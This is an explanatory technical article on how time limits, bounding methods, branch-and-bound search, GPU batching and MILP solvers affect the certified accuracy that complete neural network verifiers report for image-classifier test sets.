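# GPU time for certifying test sets with complete neural network verifiers

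## What does it mean to certify a test set, and what happens when time runs out?

An image classifier uses an image's pixel values to compute a score for each possible class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Very small changes to the pixels, even ones a person would not see, can alter that answer, and researchers call an image altered in this way an adversarial example. Neural network verification tries to prove mathematically that no such change exists for a given image. Certifying a test set means attempting this proof on every image in the set and reporting the share of images on which it succeeds. Some proofs take a fraction of a second and others would take longer than anyone can wait, so every attempt has a time limit. The reported share therefore depends on both the network and how much computing time the testers allowed.

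### The property to prove

Write x for an image, y for its correct class and fᵢ(x) for the score of class i. The perturbation radius ε is the largest change allowed to any input value. For pixels it is usually a fraction of 255, because ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each. At ε = 2/255 all 3,072 values may move by up to two steps, at the same time and each in its own direction. The images x′ within reach form the set

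B(x, ε) = { x′ : |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for every input value j },

which mathematicians call the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, although its shape is a box. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, also require x′ to be a valid image, with no value outside the normal pixel range.

The network is locally robust at x if the correct class keeps the highest score throughout the ball. A single number expresses this, the worst-case margin:

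m(x) = the minimum of f_y(x′) − fᵢ(x′) over all x′ in B(x, ε) and all wrong classes i.

If m(x) is positive, no allowed change alters the answer. Testing perturbed images cannot establish this, however many are tried, because the box has 2³⁰⁷² corners and the smallest margin may not lie at a corner. Computing the margin exactly is NP-hard, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, so every known exact method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

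### Incomplete and complete verifiers

An incomplete verifier quickly computes a lower bound on the margin instead of the exact minimum. The bound is sound, meaning it never exceeds the true minimum, so a positive bound proves robustness. A negative bound is inconclusive because the true minimum may still be positive.

A small example shows how the bound can be too low. Most of these networks are built from ReLU units, which compute ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Suppose that an internal quantity s ranges from −1 to 1 as the image varies over the ball, and that the margin equals 0.5 + ReLU(s + 1) − ReLU(s). The first ReLU term is never smaller than the second, so the margin never drops below 0.5 and the image is robust. Interval bound propagation (IBP), one of the fastest incomplete methods, bounds each term separately. The first lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so IBP's lower bound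 on the margin is 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is too low to prove robustness because it combines worst cases that occur at different values of s.

A complete verifier can recover the lost information by splitting the problem. For s ≤ 0, the second term is zero and the bound becomes 0.5. For s ≥ 0, the first term is at least 1 and the second at most 1, so the bound is again 0.5. The bound is positive in both cases, which completes the proof. Branch-and-bound, the search method in most current complete verifiers, repeats such splits as many times as necessary. Given unlimited time, a complete verifier proves or refutes every property of the networks it supports.

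*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) defines a verifier as a function that returns 1 for a proof, −1 for a counterexample and 0 for an inconclusive run, and a complete verifier as one that never returns 0. It adds that modern verifiers routinely enforce time limits and so give up completeness in practice. In the pseudocode of *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), the search continues until no subproblems remain or time runs out, and the result is "Unknown" if even one subproblem remains. A run that has proven 9,999 of 10,000 subproblems when time runs out therefore gives the same result for the image as a run that has proven none.

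Under a time limit, a complete verifier can fail to certify some images that an incomplete one certifies. Tjeng and colleagues gave their solver 1,200 seconds per image on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For one network, it reached the limit on 372 images that an earlier, incomplete method had certified. But, as they point out, a complete verifier resolves more images when the limit is longer.

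### Proven, refuted or unresolved

A correctly classified image can end up proven robust, refuted by a counterexample, or unresolved. A counterexample is easy to check, since anyone can run the network on it. We learn much less from an unresolved image, which is not necessarily fragile.

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, give good reason not to. They built networks in a way that guaranteed robustness on all 225 of their test problems, so any problem a verifier failed to prove was still robust. They ran five leading verifiers on these problems for up to 600 seconds each on a 32-core CPU server. On one family of 14 problems, PyRAT proved all 14, α,β-CROWN proved 13 and Marabou proved 2. No verifier answered more than 36 of 46 problems correctly in another family, which repeats the paired ReLU pattern of the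 example above many times inside convolutional networks. Some failures in the study were false claims of a counterexample rather than timeouts, and the paper mostly traces these to numerical tolerances. The networks are also artificial and deliberately hard, so the failure rates are a poor guide to how verifiers perform on ordinary classifiers.

Not every inconclusive run uses all its time. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) examined verifiers on networks implemented as software, with a limit of 900 seconds. More than half of the inconclusive verdicts came near the limit. Almost a third came within the first seconds, and more time would not help with those, because many verifiers rejected a large number of the problems.

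### Certified accuracy as a function of the limit

Natural accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly when unperturbed. Adversarial accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which the attacks tried found no failure within ε; an attack is a search, usually guided by gradients, for a perturbed image that the network gets wrong. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that a verifier has proven robust within ε before the time limit. For a test set of N images and a limit of T per image,

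Cert(T) = (1/N) × (number of correctly classified images proven robust within T).

Unresolved images count against the network here, exactly as refuted ones do.

On fixed software and hardware, Cert(T) cannot fall as T grows. Let tᵢ be the time the verifier would take to complete its proof for image i with no time limit, with tᵢ = ∞ if it would never finish. A correctly classified image counts at limit T exactly when tᵢ ≤ T, so every image that counts at one limit also counts at any longer one. Cert(T) rises only at the times tᵢ and is flat in between. This assumes that the search runs the same way whatever the limit. A verifier that uses a different strategy for long limits could fail to certify an image that it would have certified under a short one. An image whose proof finishes very close to the limit may also count in one run and not in the next.

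Behind the measured figures stands the true robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that really are robust within ε. (Tjeng and colleagues use the name "adversarial accuracy" for this true share, which can confuse a reader who moves between papers.) The quantities stand in a fixed order:

Cert(T) ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ adversarial accuracy.

The first inequality holds because a sound verifier proves only true statements. The second holds because a successful attack exhibits a real failure, while an unsuccessful one may have missed a failure that exists. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pair of bounds for incomplete verifiers. A complete verifier also gives its own upper bound on the true robust accuracy, which is Cert(T) plus the share of unresolved images.

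The first inequality can fail if the verifier has bugs. Troxell and colleagues found a bug that made a popular verifier report fragile networks as robust, and its developers have since corrected it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on the field's annual contest, lists 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the verifier NeuralSAT and one for the winner, α,β-CROWN.

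An invented test set of ten images shows how the figures change with the time limit. The third column gives the result the verifier would reach with no limit.

| Image | Unperturbed answer | Result without a limit | Verdict at T = 10 s | Verdict at T = 300 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | not attempted | – | – |
| 2 | correct | proof after 0.4 s | proven | proven |
| 3 | correct | proof after 0.9 s | proven | proven |
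| 4 | correct | proof after 2 s | proven | proven |
| 5 | correct | proof after 7 s | proven | proven |
| 6 | correct | counterexample after 0.2 s | refuted | refuted |
| 7 | correct | proof after 45 s | unresolved | proven |
| 8 | correct | counterexample after 160 s | unresolved | refuted |
| 9 | correct | proof after 2,400 s | unresolved | unresolved |
| 10 | correct | counterexample after 9,000 s | unresolved | unresolved |

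Natural accuracy is 90%. If a separate attack finds a failure only on image 6, adversarial accuracy is 80%. Six images (2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 9) are truly robust, so the true robust accuracy is 60%. Certified accuracy is 40% with a ten-second limit and 50% with a 300-second limit. From the verdicts alone, we would know that the true robust accuracy lies between 40% and 80% at ten seconds, and between 50% and 70% at 300. The longer limit improves both bounds, but only image 7 changes the certified accuracy. Total running time rises from 50.5 to 815.5 seconds, including 600 seconds on the two images that remain unresolved.

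Excluding unresolved images from the count, instead of counting them as failures, would break both guarantees. In the example, the result would be 67% at ten seconds (four of six resolved images) and 62.5% at 300 seconds (five of eight). Both figures are above the true value, and the figure falls as the time limit grows. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which verifies parts of networks called circuits, excludes timeouts from its robustness statistics, with a limit of 45 seconds of branch-and-bound per query. Its timeout rates in the main results were 1% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on TaxiNet, so the distortion there is probably small, but its percentages are not certified accuracies in the sense used here.

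### Where real networks fall

If every image gets a verdict, the lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy are equal. Tjeng and colleagues achieved this for an MNIST network at ε = 0.1 (on pixel values from 0 to 1) and found a true robust accuracy of 95.62%, compared with 95.89% accuracy under a standard attack. For a second network with the same architecture, the solver timed out on some images, so they could only establish that robust accuracy was between 92.79% and 95.79%. The first network was trained with an early form of certified training and the second on adversarial examples.

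Certified training uses fast incomplete bounds to estimate the worst loss anywhere in the ball, and adjusts the weights to reduce that estimate so that the finished network is easier to verify. Papers on it report certified accuracy because the aim is provable robustness. They also report natural accuracy because the training usually lowers it.

*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) reports all three accuracies for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 on CNN7, the seven-layer convolutional network used for most certified training results. With MTL-IBP, a certified training method, natural accuracy is 78.82%, adversarial accuracy 67.69% and certified accuracy 64.41%, so the true robust accuracy lies within a range of about three points. With training on adversarial examples, natural accuracy is 88.67%, adversarial accuracy is 72.41% and certified accuracy is listed as "≈ 0". That last figure is based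 on only ten images, none of which the verifier certified within 1,000 seconds. If the ten were a random sample, this result would rule out only certified accuracies above about 26%, with 95% confidence. That is still far below the 72% of images that withstood the attacks, but it is unclear how much of the gap is due to real fragility in the network and how much to the verifier running out of time.

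Timeouts can also make it unclear which of two networks from certified training is more robust. Ladner and colleagues report results for CNN7 and a wider version of it, again on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, using α,β-CROWN with a limit of 1,000 seconds. The standard network reaches a certified accuracy of 66.04% with 6.58% of images timed out, and the wider one reaches 60.28% with 14.33% timed out. Since the timed-out images may or may not be robust, the true robust accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62% for the standard network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wider one. The wider network may therefore be more robust, even though its certified accuracy is almost six points lower.

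## Why does branch-and-bound settle some images in a second and others not in an hour?

Complete verifiers finish most images quickly and spend nearly all their time on the few that remain. In *Beta-CROWN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran their verifier on 100 CIFAR-10 test cases, using a small convolutional network and a one-hour limit per case. In each case, the verifier had to determine whether one particular wrong class could overtake the correct one. It settled more than 90 cases within ten seconds, but three were still unresolved after an hour. The average was 118 seconds per case, of which the three timeouts contributed 108.

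Verifiers try their fastest methods first and start the branch-and-bound search only when these fail. An image's running time therefore depends on which stage settles it and, if it reaches the search, on how many subproblems the search examines.

### The stages before the search

A toy network shows what each stage does. Suppose that its input is a single number x, which can vary from −2 to 2 within the ball, and that the correct class leads the only wrong class by

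g(x) = c + ReLU(x + 1) − 2·ReLU(x − 1).

The constant c differs from image to image. Both ReLUs are unstable, since x + 1 ranges from −1 to 3 and x − 1 from −3 to 1. The smallest value of g is c, reached when x is −1 or less, so the image is robust whenever c is positive. For example, an image with c = 0.3 is robust.

**Adversarial attack.** The verifier first looks for a counterexample, because trying to prove a fragile image robust wastes time. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) introduced MN-BaB, a verifier that starts every run this way. On the toy image, the attack finds nothing below 0.3.

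Interval bound propagation (IBP) bounds each ReLU separately. The first is at least 0 and the second is at most 1, so the lower bound is 0.3 + 0 − 2 = −1.7. Because this is negative, the image remains undecided.

**CROWN.** This method replaces each unstable ReLU with straight lines. If the input z of a ReLU lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

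CROWN uses the lower line for a ReLU that raises the margin and the upper line for one that lowers it. It substitutes these lines layer by layer, from the output back to the input, until only a linear function of the input remains. The minimum of a linear function over a box is easy to compute, since each input value simply goes to whichever end makes the function smaller. In the toy network the upper line for ReLU(x − 1) is (x + 2)/4. With α = 1 for the other ReLU, the bound is

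0.3 + (x + 1) − 2(x + 2)/4 = 0.3 + x/2,

which is lowest at x = −2, where it equals −0.7. This is better than the interval bound because the calculation keeps track of the fact that both ReLUs depend on the same x.

Every α between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so **α-CROWN** looks for the best one. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) did this by gradient steps on a GPU, with 100 steps for the first bound on an image. In the toy network the best choice is α = 1/2, where the x terms cancel and the bound is −0.2. In deeper networks, tuning α also narrows the range from l to u at later ReLUs, which brings their straight lines closer to the true function.

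Our image is robust, but none of the three bounds proves it. Other values of c would have let it leave earlier:

| Constant c | Stage that settles the image |
|---|---|
| below 0 | adversarial attack |
| above 2 | interval bounds |
| above 1, up to 2 | CROWN with α = 1 |
| above 0.5, up to 1 | α-CROWN |
| above 0, up to 0.5 | branch-and-bound |

The images that reach the search are therefore the robust images whose true margin is smaller than the error in the best quickly computed bound, plus any fragile images that the attack missed. In a real network, that error also varies from image to image.

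### The search

Branch-and-bound removes the error by fixing unstable ReLUs one at a time. A ReLU whose input is at least zero is active and simply passes the input on. One whose input is negative is inactive and outputs zero. In either case the function is linear and needs no approximation. The search runs as follows:

1. Start a list of open subproblems that contains only the whole ball.
2. Take a subproblem from the list and choose one of its unstable ReLUs.
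3. Split it into two cases, one with the ReLU active and one with it inactive.
4. Compute a lower bound on the margin in each case.
5. Discard every case whose bound is positive or whose conditions contradict each other, and put the rest back on the list.
6. Stop when the list is empty (proven), when a counterexample turns up (refuted) or when time runs out (unresolved).

MN-BaB can find a counterexample at step 4, when it runs the real network on the input where its linear bound is lowest. If the real margin there is negative, that input is a counterexample and the search ends.

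Suppose the verifier splits x + 1 first. The table shows two bounds for each case. The plain bound fixes the split ReLUs but still minimizes over all x from −2 to 2. The other bound also uses the conditions that define the case.

| Subproblem | Plain bound | Bound using the conditions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole ball | −0.2 | – | split x + 1 |
| x + 1 ≥ 0 | −0.7 | −0.2 | split x − 1 |
| x + 1 < 0 | −1.7 | −0.2 | split x − 1 |
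| x + 1 ≥ 0 and x − 1 ≥ 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | proven |
| x + 1 ≥ 0 and x − 1 < 0 | −0.7 | 0.3 | proven |
| x + 1 < 0 and x − 1 ≥ 0 | −1.7 | unlimited | impossible, discarded |
| x + 1 < 0 and x − 1 < 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | proven |

With the conditions, the search reaches a proof after computing seven bounds. With plain bounds it would never end, because two of the last four cases have negative bounds and no unstable ReLU left to split. Xu and colleagues proved that branch-and-bound with plain linear bounds is incomplete for this reason. Their verifier calls a slower linear-programming solver when it gets stuck.

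β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, brings the conditions into the linear bound itself. Take the case where x + 1 ≥ 0 and x − 1 < 0, in which the margin equals 1.3 + x. For any multiplier β ≥ 0, the product β(x + 1) cannot be negative in this case, so subtracting it leaves a valid lower bound:

1.3 + x − β(x + 1).

At β = 0 this is the plain bound, whose minimum is −0.7 at x = −2. At β = 1 the x terms cancel and leave 0.3, the true minimum. In the impossible case, suitable multipliers push the bound up without limit, so the verifier can discard that case. Every β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound, so a few gradient steps on α and β together are enough, even if they don't reach the exact optimum.

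The choice of which ReLU to split matters as much as the bound. If the verifier splits x − 1 first, the active case has a bound of 1.3 (with α = 1) and the inactive case has a bound of 0.3 (with α = 0). Both are positive, so the search ends after three bounds instead of seven.

Verifiers cannot try every order, so they use a branching rule to choose each split. A common rule, BaBSR, quickly estimates how much splitting each unstable ReLU would raise the bound. Filtered Smart Branching (FSB) takes BaBSR's best few candidates, computes bounds for them and picks the one that raises the bound most. When Wang and colleagues replaced BaBSR with FSB on the small network from the start of this section, the average number of subproblems fell from about 510,000 to 208,000, the average time from 226 to 118 seconds, and the number of timeouts from six to three.

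### Why the running time can explode

The length of a search is roughly

running time ≈ N × t ÷ k,

where N is the number of subproblems visited, t is the time to bound one subproblem alone and k is the speed-up from bounding many at once.

With s unstable ReLUs, there are up to 2ˢ ways to fix all of them. If the search has to reach every combination, it visits 2ˢ⁺¹ − 1 subproblems, counting the intermediate ones. For the toy network, s = 2 gives the seven rows of the table. Suppose a verifier takes 10 milliseconds to bound one subproblem and batching makes it 100 times faster, so it bounds 10,000 subproblems a second. The worst case then takes three and a half minutes with 20 unstable ReLUs, two and a half days with 30 and about seven years with 40. A GPU ten times as fast could handle only three more unstable ReLUs in the same time.

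Searches rarely come near the worst case, because a positive bound on a subproblem settles it without further splitting. The small network in the β-CROWN experiments has 3,172 ReLUs, and a search through all combinations of even a few dozen unstable ones would not have finished within the hour. The total number of ReLUs also predicts difficulty poorly. A deeper network in the same experiments has 3,756, but its searches visited only 41 subproblems on average and none timed out.

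The time depends on how far each split raises the bound. If an image has a large margin, a few good splits may raise the bound above zero in every case. If the margin is small, or if the error in the bound comes from many ReLUs that each contribute a little, each split leaves two open cases that are almost as hard as the original, and the number of cases roughly doubles with every level of the search.

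### What the GPU does in a batch

An image's subproblems all use the same network weights. They differ in which ReLUs are fixed, the ranges of the remaining ones, and the values of α and β. A GPU can therefore multiply the weight matrices by the coefficients of many subproblems in one operation. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes α,β-CROWN as bounding thousands of subproblems in parallel this way. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on verifying control systems, puts the number at tens of thousands.

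GPU memory limits the batch size, because the GPU has to store separate coefficients, ranges and multipliers for each subproblem. Larger networks need more memory per subproblem, so fewer fit. On a GTX 1080 Ti, Xu and colleagues took 400 subproblems at a time from the list for their smallest network and 200 for two larger ones.

Verifiers also give up some precision to save memory. The tightest version of β-CROWN would tune a separate set of α values for every neuron whose range it computes, and in a network with L layers of d neurons, the number of values would grow as L²d². Wang and colleagues share one set among all the neurons in a layer, which reduces the growth to L²d. Even so, Ferrari and colleagues could not find settings that kept β-CROWN from running out of memory on ConvSuper, the largest MNIST network in their comparison.

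The gain from batching is much smaller than the batch size. Xu and colleagues ran their verifier with and without batches:

| Test cases | Average time without batches | Average time with batches | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| small network, easy | 94 s | 12 s | 7.9 |
| small network, medium | 362 s | 42 s | 8.6 |
| small network, hard | 1,384 s | 634 s | 2.2 |
| wider network | 737 s | 375 s | 2.0 |
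| deeper network | 287 s | 82 s | 3.5 |

Timeouts hide some of the gain on the hard cases, since a run that reaches the one-hour limit counts as one hour however fast the verifier works. Partly filled batches also limit the gain. Each search starts with a single subproblem and, even if it closes no subproblems, needs nine rounds of doubling to fill a batch of 400. A search that ends after 41 subproblems never fills one. This is consistent with the figures of Wang and colleagues, whose verifier averaged about 1,760 subproblems a second on the small network, where searches were long, and about seven a second on the deeper one, where they were short.

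Batching does not make up for loose bounds. When Xu and colleagues kept the batches but stopped tuning α, the easy cases took 587 seconds on average, compared with 522 for their baseline, an older verifier that solved linear programs on a CPU.

### Many cheap subproblems or fewer expensive ones

Verifiers differ in how they balance N against t. α,β-CROWN, the competition winner, keeps t small. It computes fairly loose bounds quickly, handles the split conditions with β multipliers, and works through very large numbers of subproblems on the GPU.

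MN-BaB spends more time on each subproblem so that it needs fewer. Its bounds use multi-neuron constraints, which are inequalities that link the outputs of several ReLUs. The toy network shows what these can add. CROWN bounds its two ReLUs separately and so allows combinations of outputs that no single x can produce. But for every x from −2 to 2,

ReLU(x + 1) ≥ 2·ReLU(x − 1).

With this one inequality the margin is at least c, which proves the image robust without any split. In a real network the verifier has to compute such inequalities for many groups of ReLUs and then tune another set of multipliers to enforce them. Ferrari and colleagues measured the effect on ResNet6-A, a small residual network. Without any splitting, the multi-neuron constraints raised the number of certified images from 30 to 39 out of 100 and the average time from 0.4 to 13.2 seconds.

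MN-BaB also has its own branching rules. Active Constraint Score branching (ACS) uses the tuned multipliers to measure how strongly each ReLU affects the bound through the multi-neuron constraints, then splits the ReLU with the largest total effect. Cost Adjusted Branching (CAB) divides the expected gain of a split by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the new bounds. This favours ReLUs in later layers, because after a split MN-BaB recomputes ranges only for the layers that follow.

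On the two ResNet6 networks, multi-neuron constraints cut the number of subproblems by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and ACS cut it by another factor of 10 to 100. Average times fell by much less. On ResNet6-A, adding the constraints under BaBSR reduced the average from 247 to 213 seconds and raised the number of certified images from 42 to 47. Each bound took longer to compute, and timeouts dominated the average in both versions.

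Ferrari and colleagues compared MN-BaB with the leading verifiers of 2022, running MN-BaB on a single RTX 2080 Ti. The table below gives their CIFAR-10 results, with MN-BaB using ACS and CAB. The upper bound in the last column is the adversarial accuracy.

| Network | ε | ERAN | β-CROWN | MN-BaB | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvSmall | 2/255 | 47.2%, 54 s | 46.3%, 18 s | 45.8%, 18 s | 48.1% |
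| ConvBig | 2/255 | 48.2%, 128 s | 50.3%, 55 s | 51.5%, 37 s | 55.0% |
| ResNet6-A | 1/255 | 45%, 115 s | 52%, 263 s | 55%, 171 s | 75% |
| ResNet6-B | 1/255 | 66%, 49 s | 67%, 106 s | 67%, 38 s | 71% |
| ResNet8-A | 1/255 | 11%, 363 s | 18%, 497 s | 23%, 371 s | 70% |

ERAN combines multi-neuron constraints with a partial MILP encoding, and it certified the most images on the smallest network. MN-BaB had the advantage on the larger and less regularised networks, where fixing one ReLU among many has little effect and a tighter bound is worth the extra computation. The paper's headline gain of up to 28% matches the ResNet8-A row, where MN-BaB certified 23 images and β-CROWN 18. That is a difference of five images, and each ResNet result covers only 100.

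The comparison on the two convolutional networks is weaker because Ferrari and colleagues copied β-CROWN's figures from its paper. Wang and colleagues now list 51.6% for ConvBig, slightly above MN-BaB's result.

Both designs have changed since then. Mao and colleagues still used MN-BaB for CTBENCH in 2025. α,β-CROWN has come closer to the multi-neuron approach by adding cutting planes, as Ladner and colleagues describe. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports a further method that clips away parts of subproblems.

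### How training changes the difficulty

Training affects both how many ReLUs are unstable and how much error they introduce. Mao and colleagues estimated the share of unstable ReLUs in CNN7 networks trained for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. They got a lower estimate by feeding 50 randomly perturbed copies of an image through the network and counting the ReLUs that were active for some copies and inactive for others. They got an upper estimate by counting every ReLU that interval bounds could not show to be stable.

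They also recorded how many images each stage of verification certified. They ran IBP first, then CROWN-IBP, a form of CROWN that takes little compute and gets the ranges of the hidden ReLUs from IBP. MN-BaB ran only on the remaining images. All columns except the one for unstable ReLUs give shares of the test set, and each later stage's share includes the images certified before it.

| Training method | Unstable ReLUs | Certified by IBP | By CROWN-IBP | By MN-BaB | Adversarial accuracy |
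|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.97–1.26% | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| CROWN-IBP | 1.16–1.69% | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% | 57.28% |
| TAPS | 1.00–1.68% | 28.22% | 50.14% | 61.27% | 62.62% |
| STAPS | 1.32–2.64% | 0.72% | 30.92% | 64.21% | 66.09% |
| SABR | 1.37–2.82% | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% | 65.56% |
| MTL-IBP | 1.53–3.42% | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

The network trained with IBP hardly needs a complete verifier. Interval bounds certify 54.22% of the images, and branch-and-bound adds less than 1.5 percentage points to what the faster stages achieve, because the training computes its loss from the same interval bounds. This training also lowers natural accuracy to only 67.49%.

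MTL-IBP mixes a loss on adversarial examples with the IBP loss, which has a weight of only 0.01 here. Natural accuracy is about 11 points higher than for the network trained with IBP, but interval bounds certify 62 of the 10,000 test images. The attacks fail on at least 4,438 images that still need branch-and-bound, compared with at least 153 for the IBP network.

In a hypothetical network with 10,000 ReLUs, the estimated percentages would mean 97 to 126 unstable ReLUs after IBP training and 153 to 342 after MTL-IBP. Even 97 is far too many for a search to try every combination of active and inactive states, so every proof depends on closing cases early.

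The networks trained with CROWN-IBP and TAPS have nearly the same estimated share of unstable ReLUs, but branch-and-bound adds 2.3 points of certified accuracy for CROWN-IBP and 11.1 for TAPS. So the effect of the unstable ReLUs on the margin must matter as well as their number.

The two ResNet6 networks of Ferrari and colleagues show a similar effect without certified training. They have the same architecture, and both were trained on adversarial examples, with perturbations of up to 4/255 for ResNet6-A and 8/255 for ResNet6-B. ResNet6-B has lower natural accuracy (79% against 84%), but MN-BaB certified 67 of its 100 images in an average of 38 seconds, compared with 55 in an average of 171 seconds for ResNet6-A.

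Adversarial training alone still leaves far more unstable ReLUs than certified training. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, Mao and colleagues found about three times as many after EDAC, a strong adversarial training method, as after IBP training. This helps explain why MN-BaB failed on all ten images tried for each of their adversarially trained networks.

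## How long do mixed-integer solvers take, and what did the move to GPUs change?

Before GPU verifiers existed, researchers often gave the entire verification problem to a general-purpose solver running on CPUs. They wrote the problem as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), in which every constraint is a linear inequality and some variables must be whole numbers. A MILP can represent a ReLU network exactly, so the solver acts as a complete verifier.

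### Encoding a ReLU

Let z be the input of an unstable ReLU and y its output, and suppose that z always lies between l < 0 and u > 0 within the ball. The encoding adds a binary variable a, which is 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 if it is inactive, and four inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

With a = 0, the first and third inequalities force y to be 0. With a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z. A stable ReLU needs no binary variable.

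The solver runs its own branch-and-bound search over the binary variables. It first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program (LP). It then fixes variables to 0 or 1 where the LP bound is too low. In the relaxed problem, y can rise as far as u(z − l)/(u − l), the same upper line that CROWN uses. At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows values up to −ul/(u − l). This error is 0.75 if z ranges from −3 to 1, and 5 if the solver has only the looser bounds −10 and 10.

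In the toy network of the previous section, with c = 0.3, the first LP gives a bound of −0.2, the same as α-CROWN. If the solver had the looser range of −10 to 10 for x − 1, its first bound would be −7.7. It would still reach the correct verdict, but could need far more branching. In a deep network, loose ranges in early layers also widen the ranges in later ones and make more ReLUs appear unstable.

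Tjeng and colleagues therefore spent most of their computing time calculating l and u. Their verifier first computes interval bounds. If these leave a ReLU unstable, it solves LPs for the ReLU's largest and smallest possible input, stopping early if one LP determines the input's sign. On a small MNIST network at ε = 0.1, an image took 3.52 seconds on average, of which 3.44 went into computing bounds. When they computed the bounds over all valid images instead of the ball, the average rose to 58 seconds, and the search solved about 650 LPs per image instead of two. Several earlier verifiers had replaced l and u by −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u. With that change alone, the average was 4,598 seconds, and 3% of images timed out.

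### Whole test sets on eight CPUs

Tjeng and colleagues ran the verifier on the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, of 10,000 images each. They used Gurobi, a commercial solver, on a virtual machine with eight CPUs and 8 GB of memory. Their 1,200-second limit applied only to the search, not to computing bounds. The table gives most of their results, with the unresolved share calculated from their upper and lower bounds on the error.

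| Test set and ε | Network (number of ReLUs) | Training | Mean time per image | Certified accuracy | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | small convolutional (4,804) | certified, LP-based | 3.5 s | 95.62% | 0 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | large convolutional (48,064) | certified, LP-based | 46.3 s | 97.26% | 0.01% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | small convolutional (4,804) | adversarial | 135.7 s | 92.79% | 3.00% |
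| MNIST, 0.1 | two hidden layers (400) | adversarial | 3.7 s | 90.26% | 0 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | one hidden layer (500) | certified, semidefinite | 312.4 s | 69.19% | 16.45% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | small convolutional (4,804) | certified, LP-based | 5.1 s | 74.21% | 0 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | large convolutional (48,064) | certified, LP-based | 98.8 s | 75.81% | 0.07% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | small convolutional (6,244) | certified, LP-based | 22.4 s | 49.80% | 0.36% |
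| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | residual (107,496) | certified, LP-based | 15.2 s | 22.40% | 0.31% |

At 3.5 seconds per image, the whole test set takes about ten hours on the eight-CPU machine, or 80 CPU hours. At 312 seconds per image, it would take 36 days. The network that takes 312 seconds has only 500 ReLUs, but on average 298 are unstable, and the bounds computed before the search never ruled out a wrong class. The large convolutional network has almost a hundred times as many ReLUs but about the same number of unstable ones (312 at ε = 0.1), and its bounds ruled out nearly seven of the nine wrong classes.

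In every row except the one for the 500-ReLU network, the solver settled at least half of the images without exploring any nodes of the search tree. The residual network's average is low partly because the network classifies only 27% of images correctly, and the rest need no proof.

On the 500-ReLU network, the 16.45% of images that timed out at 1,200 seconds account for 197 of the 312 seconds in the average time per image. Tjeng and colleagues noticed that many of the network's weights were close to zero, so they set the smallest 80% of weights in the first layer and 25% in the second to zero, and rescaled the others. Natural accuracy barely changed, from 95.82% to 95.78%. The average time fell to 70 seconds, the timeouts fell to 3.2%, and certified accuracy rose from 69.19% to 81.74%. The solver also found slightly more counterexamples (the proven error, which includes misclassified images,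 rose from 14.36% to 15.03%), so certified accuracy rose because the network was easier to verify, and there is no sign that it became more robust.

The choice of solver also affected the reported accuracy. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced Gurobi with GLPK, a free solver, for the small convolutional network at ε = 0.1, the average time rose from 3.5 to 35.8 seconds. Certified accuracy fell from 95.62% to 92.70% because almost 4% of images timed out.

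### Early comparisons on CPUs

The solver also matters in one of the best-known early comparisons, which used ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and six layers of 50 ReLUs. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) compared several complete verifiers on 188 ACAS Xu properties, using a single CPU core. Reluplex, a 2017 verifier that combines logical case analysis with linear programming, solved 79.26% of them in two hours each. The paper's own best method, BaBSB, solved 98.40% in one hour and needed about a hundredth of the time to match Reluplex's success rate.

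BaBSB took longer than Reluplex on each subproblem (1.81 seconds compared with 0.30), but it computed tighter bounds and so needed far fewer subproblems. Some of the hundredfold difference may come from the solver, because Bunel and colleagues left Reluplex running on GLPK while their own methods used Gurobi, as they warn readers.

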